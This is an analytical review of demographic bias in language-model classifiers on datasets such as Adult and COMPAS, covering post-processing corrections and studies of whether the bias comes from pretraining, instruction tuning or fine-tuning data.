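One way to equalize error rates between the sexes in GPT-3.5's zero-shot answers on Adult is to change about 46% of men's high-income predictions to low and about 14% of women's low-income predictions to high. Both sexes would then have a true positive rate of 45% and a false positive rate of 16%, and the parity gap would shrink from -0.399 to about -0.05. But switching labels cannot recover information that the model failed to use, and accuracy would fall from about 79% to 74%, below the 76% that comes from predicting a low income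 for everyone. Two men with identical records could also get different answers.

Accuracy falls less when the original predictions are better. Li and colleagues applied a method of this kind to traditional classifiers. On the Adult dataset, the parity gap between sexes fell from 0.181 to 0.105 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.096 to 0.037, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. On COMPAS, both gaps between racial groups fell to about 0.02, while accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.5%.

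Xian and colleagues developed a method that uses the model's probabilities instead of its written labels. It also works when the person's group is unknown at the time of the decision. For Adult, they removed sex from the records and proceeded as follows:

1. Ask the language model whether the person earns more than $50,000, and record the probability of each answer.
2. Ask for the person's sex, once on the assumption that the income is high and once on the assumption that it is low.
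3. Combine the answers into four probabilities, one for each pairing of sex and income, and use logistic regression to refit them to labelled examples.
4. Train a small classifier on these four numbers, with a limit on the gap it may have.

The guess about sex is useful because the most accurate classifier that meets a parity limit depends on both probabilities. With two groups, its rule has the form

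$$\hat{Y}=1 \ \text{ if } \ P(Y=1 \mid x)+\lambda\,P(d \mid x)>\tau,$$

where training sets $\lambda$ and $\tau$ to meet the limit. Suppose $\lambda=0.2$ and $\tau=0.6$, and two people each have a 45% chance of a high income. If one is 90% likely to be a woman, her score is 0.63 and she gets the favourable prediction. If the other is 10% likely to be a woman, the score is 0.47 and the prediction is unfavourable. The rule never sees anyone's recorded sex but still favours people who seem to be women, so it may face the same legal objection as an instruction to do so.

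The user of this method sets the limit on the gap, so no single figure describes the gap that remains. Xian and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against the size of the gap and compare the areas under the curves. The most accurate classifier they built from a language model's predictions or internal representations marks one end of the range. Its parity gap was 0.177 on Adult and 0.220 on COMPAS, and its gap in true positive rates on Adult was only 0.053. A classifier that gives everyone the more common label, and so has no gap, marks the other end. With GPT-4o and three open models, their method was generally more accurate for a given gap than mixing the answers of an unconstrained classifier with that constant label.

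With fewer than 1,000 labelled examples from Adult, the four probabilities were also better inputs for a small classifier than the original table, which has 97 columns after preparation, or the thousands of numbers in an open model's internal representation. Small classifiers overfit when they have many inputs and few examples. With more data, the four-number classifier stopped improving, and both alternatives did better. Four numbers can't capture everything in a person's record, so an organization with a large dataset would do better to train on the original table.

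Leaving out the guesses about group membership worsened the trade-off in nearly all cases. COMPAS was an exception, probably because the language model could not predict race well from the remaining features. The method also needs probabilities, and some commercial services return only text. Xian and colleagues suggest asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or asking the model to state a probability.

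In other studies too, the kind of correction mattered more than access to the model's weights. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) kept a traditional model fixed and trained a separate correction for its predictions. On Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, the trade-off between fairness and accuracy was almost the same as with adversarial debiasing during training. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examined early warning systems controlled by outside vendors and had much less success adjusting a single decision threshold for everyone. Lowering the threshold from about 0.50 to between 0.39 and 0.46 changed the results only modestly, because one threshold cannot equalize selection rates between groups with different base rates.

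## Whether the remaining bias comes from pretraining

Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 inherited its biases from its pretraining corpus, and "not only from the downstream task datasets". This is close to true by definition for zero-shot classification, because the model has been given no labels from the task. Once the model has learned from labelled records, the source of the remaining gap is harder to identify, because the labels are a second possible source.

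### The argument for inheritance

The argument in the paper can be set out in three steps:

1. A traditional classifier learns only from the task data, so its gap shows how much bias those data produce.
2. A language model that learns from the same data has a larger gap.
3. The excess therefore comes from pretraining.

A dataset probably does not produce a fixed amount of bias. On Adult, the random forest and the neural network learned from the same records without any pretraining, yet their equal opportunity gaps were about 0.20 and 0.125. With 50 demonstrations, GPT-3.5 had a gap of 0.271, about 0.07 wider than the forest's. The forest and the neural network differ by roughly the same amount, so the choice of algorithm could explain this difference. GPT-3.5's zero-shot gap of 0.483 is too wide to attribute to the choice of algorithm.

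The models in the demonstration experiment also had different data, since the forest was trained on the whole training set while each prompt held only 50 records, including about two high-earning women. A forest trained on 50 random records would probably miss many high-earning women too. Training many such forests would give a fairer baseline, and some of GPT-3.5's excess might disappear.

Fine-tuning gave GPT-3.5 the whole training set, and its gaps were then no larger than those of the traditional classifiers taken together. By the paper's own reasoning, that leaves no excess to attribute to pretraining, so the comparison no longer provides evidence of inherited bias. Some could still be present, particularly on COMPAS, where the fine-tuned model's lower accuracy may have hidden it.

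Even if the excess is real, it may not come from pretraining. Liu and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 had also gone through instruction tuning and training on human preferences, and either could have changed how it treats women and men. The wording of the prompt is another possible cause, and the label-flipping results do not show whether pretraining is responsible.

### What an experiment would have to vary

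Write $G(P, D)$ for the group gap of a model with pretraining $P$ after it has learned from task data $D$. The two effects in dispute are

$$\text{effect of pretraining} = G(P_1, D) - G(P_0, D),$$

$$\text{effect of task data} = G(P, D_1) - G(P, D_0),$$

with the architecture, size, instruction tuning and prompt held fixed. Comparing GPT-3.5 with a random forest changes nearly all of these at once. A proper comparison could set GPT-3.5 against the same network with random starting weights, or against a copy pretrained on different text. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, describe pretraining one model on several corpora and then fine-tuning each version identically, but they rejected this design as too costly.

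The effects of pretraining and task data need not add up to the whole gap. Suppose that web text and the Adult labels both link men with high incomes, and that either is enough for a model to learn the link. An experiment that removed the link from only one source would find almost no effect, because the model would still learn it from the other. A full test needs all four combinations of biased and unbiased pretraining with biased and unbiased task data.

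### Fine-tuned classifiers

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, came close to running that test, though on text rather than tables. They named the idea under test the bias transfer hypothesis, which holds that a pretrained model's stereotypes carry over into harmful behaviour on a later task. Their model was RoBERTa, which learns by filling in missing words, and they fine-tuned it on two tasks:

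- predicting which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed;
- deciding whether a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages is toxic, using almost 130,000 comments.

For biographies, the study compared true positive rates between people described as "she" and as "he". For comments, it measured how often the model flagged harmless mentions of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim". It also measured bias before fine-tuning, using the probability of each pronoun in sentences such as "she is a nurse" and the sentiment of the words the model used to complete sentences about each group.

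Changing the pretrained model made little difference. One method removed a "bias direction" from the model's word representations, which reduced the pronoun bias, but after fine-tuning the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to identify surgeons correctly if they were male. Even a copy of RoBERTa with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations (a correlation of 0.93 with the pretrained version), so training on the biographies alone was evidently enough to produce it. For toxicity, the correlation was 0.64, but the copy without pretraining is a weaker control there because it was only 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained version.

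Steed and colleagues then used regression to compare the two sources of bias. In the biographies, a 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. That ratio rose by only 0.5% with a reduction in the pretrained model's bias as large as the one the debiasing method achieved for nurses. In the comments, a 10% increase in toxic mentions of a group was associated with a 6.3% rise in its false positive rate, compared with a 3.7% rise for a large increase in the pretrained model's negative sentiment.

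The regression is weaker evidence than the result from the copy without pretraining. A few sentence templates measure a model's stereotypes only roughly, and that noise shrinks the stereotypes' apparent effect, while the share of women in an occupation is counted exactly. The stereotypes and the share of women also have a common cause, since the same culture produced the pretraining text and the biographies.

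#### When simple changes to the data fail

If the fine-tuning data caused the gaps, balancing those data should reduce them. Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, but the pretrained model's gaps hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the original pattern). Biographies of male and female surgeons, for example, can still differ when there are equal numbers of each. This could also limit resampling by group and label in tabular data.

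They also deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term. The pretrained model still had nearly the same pattern of false alarms, with a correlation of 0.93, and it classified the single word "gay" as toxic. The model without pretraining no longer showed the pattern (a correlation of 0.09, not statistically significant). Both models had the same architecture and fine-tuning data, so pretraining caused this difference. But a few mentions of identity terms in the fine-tuning data were enough to give the model without pretraining the same biases.

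The pattern remained when either pretraining or the mentions were removed, and disappeared only when both were gone. This is what one would expect if either source can produce the bias by itself. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* is therefore evidence against the claim that pretraining determines the final gap, but it also contains some of the clearest evidence that pretraining can cause one.

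Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this design with BERT, a model of about 110 million parameters. The fine-tuning data again had more weight in their regression than the pretrained model's bias, and balancing the pronouns again failed. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 common words that BERT represents most similarly to "he" or "she". This reduced the pretrained model's gap in every occupation, and without pretraining the gap almost vanished.

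They write in their abstract that even slight changes to the fine-tuning data have a significant effect on a pretrained model, which conflicts with their result for balancing. The kind of change seems to matter more than its size. Deleting the proxy words removed information the model was using to tell women from men, whereas balancing left that information in every biography. In the Adult dataset, "Husband" and "Wife" similarly indicate gender.

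#### How much fine-tuning data it takes

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, studied the same problem in image classifiers, where they could pretrain the models themselves. They trained one model to tell women from men in photographs of celebrities, so that its internal features were strongly gendered. They trained control models of the same architecture to recognize hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,024 images to detect one of 11 other attributes, and compared false positive rates for women and men.

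The gendered model produced a wider gap than every control for four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Pretraining mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and when the attribute was harder to see than gender. It mattered less as the number of images grew. The gendered and control models became equally fair at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

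Small changes to the fine-tuning images could offset much of the bias. In the original data, 20% of the people with bags under their eyes were women. With MoCo, a widely used pretrained model, the false positive rates for women and men differed by 0.46. Raising women's share to 30% cut the difference to 0.27 and left the area under the curve, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, at 0.88. At 40%, the difference was 0.05 and the area was 0.85. Reweighting the existing images to reach 40% reduced the difference less, to 0.17.

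If language models behaved the same way, fine-tuning on Adult's roughly 30,000 training records would leave little inherited bias, while fine-tuning on German Credit's thousand records might leave more. The thresholds themselves cannot be applied to language models, because they come from one image architecture and because a model trained specifically to recognize gender is an extreme case of biased pretraining.

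#### Debiasing before fine-tuning

Some changes made before the final round of fine-tuning survive it. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset to detect hate speech, with a penalty for relying on group names such as "Muslim". They then replaced the final classification layer and fine-tuned the model on new data without the penalty.

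The table shows results for two collections of posts, one from the social network Gab and one from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The measure adds up how far the false positive rate for each group name lies from the overall rate, so lower is better.

| Treatment | First half of Gab, then second half | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
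| Both datasets, no penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both datasets, penalty on the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final dataset only, with penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

When both rounds used posts from Gab, the penalty clearly had a lasting effect. When the rounds used posts from different sites, most of the improvement came simply from training on a second hate speech dataset. The penalty lowered the measure by a further 1.8 and 1.4 points, which is within the variation between runs.

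Penalizing reliance on group names during the final training worked even better in all three cases. Detecting offensive tweets was an exception. Debiasing the final task directly did not reduce false alarms on African American English, but starting from a model debiased on similar data did. The benefit of earlier debiasing did not carry over to working out whom a pronoun refers to. Models that had first learned to classify occupations were more biased on this task than models trained on it directly, and debiasing the first stage removed only part of the added bias.

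Jin and colleagues changed the whole network while it learned a related task, whereas the debiasing method that failed for Steed and colleagues only adjusted word representations. That probably explains much of the difference in their results. Jin and colleagues also found that the debiased model started the second round of training with only a weak tendency to change its reliance on group names, so ordinary training was less likely to restore that reliance.

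### Prompted models

Prompting involves no training on task data, so it does not overwrite what the model learned earlier. Two studies from Apple tested whether bias persists in this setting. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B and 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to longer prompts, more debiasing methods and other kinds of bias.

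Both studies use WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. The task is to identify which of the two people the pronoun refers to. Half of the sentences make this clear and half are ambiguous. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers take the rate at which the model picks it when the pronoun is male and subtract the rate when the pronoun is female. A positive difference means the model treats the occupation as male. The model's overall bias is the average of the absolute values of these differences.

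They measured this twice for each model. The "before prompting" measurement uses the probabilities the model gives to each occupation as the continuation of a plain sentence. The measurement after prompting uses the model's answers to a multiple-choice question that includes "Unknown" as an option. Across occupations, the two measurements had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models. The correlation was still 0.92 or higher when the models were asked to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny.

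#### Correlation and the amount of bias

A high correlation does not mean that the amount of bias stayed the same. Let $b_j$ be the bias for occupation $j$ before prompting, and suppose that the prompt multiplies every one by the same positive number $c$:

$$b'_j = c\,b_j.$$

The correlation between $b$ and $b'$ is then 1, even if $c$ is 0.1 and nine-tenths of the bias has gone. Correlation shows whether the same occupations remain the most male and the most female. WinoBias uses occupations with strong gender stereotypes, so a model that still separates male-stereotyped from female-stereotyped occupations will tend to have a high correlation, however small the differences become.

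This happened to a considerable extent in Llama 3 70B. Its average bias fell from 22.0% before prompting to 9.9% with a zero-shot prompt, while the correlation was 0.94. The table gives Sivakumar and colleagues' results for the smaller Llama 3 8B.

| Prompt | Average bias | Correlation with bias before prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Before prompting | 36.9% | – |
| Zero-shot | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| 100 examples that follow stereotypes | 30.6% | 0.97 |
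| 100 examples that contradict stereotypes | 20.6% | 0.92 |
| The same, with more of the most biased occupations | 15.1% | 0.91 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| "Most" people in an occupation have the unexpected gender | 9.3% | -0.47 |
| "All" people in an occupation have the unexpected gender | 18.1% | -0.62 |

With 20 to 100 examples, the correlation never fell below 0.90. But examples chosen to contradict stereotypes about the most biased occupations reduced the average bias from 27.8% to 15.1%. That reduction matters more than the correlation to a person affected by the decision.

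The last two prompts reversed the model's bias. They state outright that most or all flutists are men, for example, and the model then tended to favour the unexpected gender. A prompt can therefore counteract what a model learned in pretraining, though a false statement about who does which job is hardly a fair way to correct bias.

None of the debiasing prompts worked reliably across models. The placeholder method, which first presents the question without gendered words, cut the correlation to 0.69 in Llama 3 8B but left it at 0.88 in the 70B version, 0.93 in Falcon and 0.95 in Mistral. Statements about "all" people reversed the pattern in every model except Falcon, where the correlation was still 0.87. Two methods that had the model explain or reconsider its answer slightly increased Llama 3 8B's average bias. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model respond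 to debiasing prompts, but four models are too few to establish this.

#### What the Apple studies can establish

Both measurements come from the same weights, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. The models in the main experiments had also already been instruction-tuned, so their bias before prompting could come from instruction tuning as well as pretraining. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore also tested Mistral and Falcon without instruction tuning. The correlations between bias before and after prompting were again at least 0.96. Instruction tuning itself changed the pattern of bias very little (correlations of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon).

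This makes pretraining the most likely source, but the study explicitly makes no claim about causation. It did not change the pretraining data or the weights. Correlations were also weaker for some other attributes. In multiple-choice questions about pairs of people, they were at least 0.98 for age, but the lower limits were only 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

In pronoun resolution, Llama 3 8B's zero-shot bias was 48.7% in ambiguous sentences but only 7.3% where the sentence settled the answer. Stereotypes mattered most when the text gave the model no other evidence. An Adult record falls between these two cases, since education and working hours are informative but do not determine income. Unlike Adult, WinoBias has no base rates that could account for a difference between women and men.

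### Pretraining or instruction tuning

Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning with a method they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of instructions with answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds per combination. They then scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. Stereotyping is one of these, but most are errors of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate.

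Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instructions, the opposite of what we would expect if instruction tuning created the biases. A standard measure of clustering, which runs from -1 to 1, was 0.104 for models grouped by pretraining and 0.028 for models grouped by instructions. Both scores are low, so neither grouping is tight, but only the grouping by pretraining was statistically significant. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on two instruction sets showed the same pattern.

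One result complicates the idea that models inherit their bias from pretraining. On a test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both pretrained models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and -0.03 for T5). After their original instruction tuning, OLMo scored -0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The direction of the bias mostly followed the pretrained model even when the researchers swapped the instruction data. Testing the models straight after pretraining would have missed this difference. Itzhak and colleagues interpret it as a latent bias that instruction tuning reveals.

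Cross-tuning holds the instructions fixed but does not isolate the effect of the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, and either could affect their biases. The study supports the claim that biases depend more on the base model than on the instruction data, but it does not establish that they come from the pretraining text.

#### Bias during training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined when bias appears by testing more than 780 checkpoints, which are versions of language models saved at different points in training. Each test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one description, such as calling the people of a country lazy or diligent. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

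In OLMo 2 1B, the bias score rose most sharply during the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pretraining, as the model was acquiring general language skills. It then changed little, including during instruction tuning and later reinforcement learning. Models also tended to prefer the stereotypes whose words occurred together more often in their pretraining text. This association was absent at the start and consistently significant from step 2,000. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model learns stereotypes from the same word patterns that make it fluent.

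They also had access to 25 one-billion-parameter models pretrained on different mixtures of text but otherwise in the same way, which is close to the experiment that Itzhak and colleagues considered too costly. The mixtures made surprisingly little difference. On one benchmark, models trained on five blends of two large corpora scored between 61.0% and 63.5%, and the score did not steadily rise or fall as the share of one corpus grew. Leaving out text from Reddit brought the gender score closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race score in opposite directions.

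The small differences between ordinary corpora suggest that choosing another general web corpus is unlikely to remove the bias. The text may still matter, since all of these corpora may contain much the same stereotypes. The random seed also matters, at least for particular groups. Among ten models of 410 million parameters that differed only in their seed, overall scores on one benchmark varied by 3.9 percentage points, while scores for physical appearance varied by 19.4.

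To test whether later training replaced the mechanism behind these preferences, the researchers disrupted a model's representation of the group named in a sentence. They then restored the model's internal activations one position at a time and measured how much of the stereotypical preference returned. Activations taken from a model before instruction tuning worked about as well in the tuned version, and vice versa. Later training seems to have kept the same mechanism but changed the strength of some preferences. The preference for stereotypes about professions, for example, rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

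The evidence from Yahia and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. The later stages they studied were general training, and none aimed to remove a particular bias or teach a labelled task. Their tests also measure the probability of sentences, which can behave differently from decisions about people. In Wang, Shen and Thaler's comparison of hiring decisions, the same kind of later training clearly changed how models treated women, Black candidates and disabled candidates.

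### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies adapt their models. Prompting adds evidence but doesn't change the associations the model has learned. General instruction tuning changes the weights, but usually does little to weaken associations about who tends to be a nurse or a surgeon. Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled cases trains the model directly to match those labels, so they largely determine the gap, unless they are few or contain no information about the group. This would explain why GPT-3.5 has a wide zero-shot gap on Adult but nearly matches the labels after fine-tuning.

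The type of model could also matter. Sivakumar and colleagues note that earlier tests of the bias transfer hypothesis mostly used models that fill in missing words. Those models are much smaller than the ones people now prompt, and they learn differently. However, GPT-3.5 belongs to the newer type, and fine-tuning still made its gaps similar to those of traditional classifiers. The method of adaptation therefore seems to matter more than the type of model, though no study here compared prompting and fine-tuning across both types.

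The correlations in these studies depend partly on the measures used. Studies of fine-tuning often compare a stereotype score with an error rate on another task, and these measures may have a low correlation even when bias carries over from pretraining. The Apple studies use the same sentences and almost the same measure for both scores, which favours a high correlation. The comparison with an untrained copy of RoBERTa avoids this problem because it needs no stereotype score. It is the strongest evidence that task data can produce a gap without pretraining.

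Some results for tabular data cannot be explained by pretraining alone or by task data alone. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on the same COMPAS records, GPT-4o-mini ended up with a far wider racial gap. The labels alone cannot explain that difference, and some of it could come from pretraining, instruction tuning or the fine-tuning settings. But debiasing the records removed most of GPT-4o-mini's gap, so changing the task data was enough to outweigh any bias the model already had.

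The 25 models pretrained on different mixtures of text would allow a more direct test. Researchers could fine-tune each model and a copy with random starting weights on Adult, once with the original labels and once with the base rates of women and men made equal. Repeating this with several seeds per model would show how much of the variation is chance. Because the existing mixtures have similar stereotype scores, the test would also need at least one model pretrained on text with the usual links between gender and work removed or reversed.
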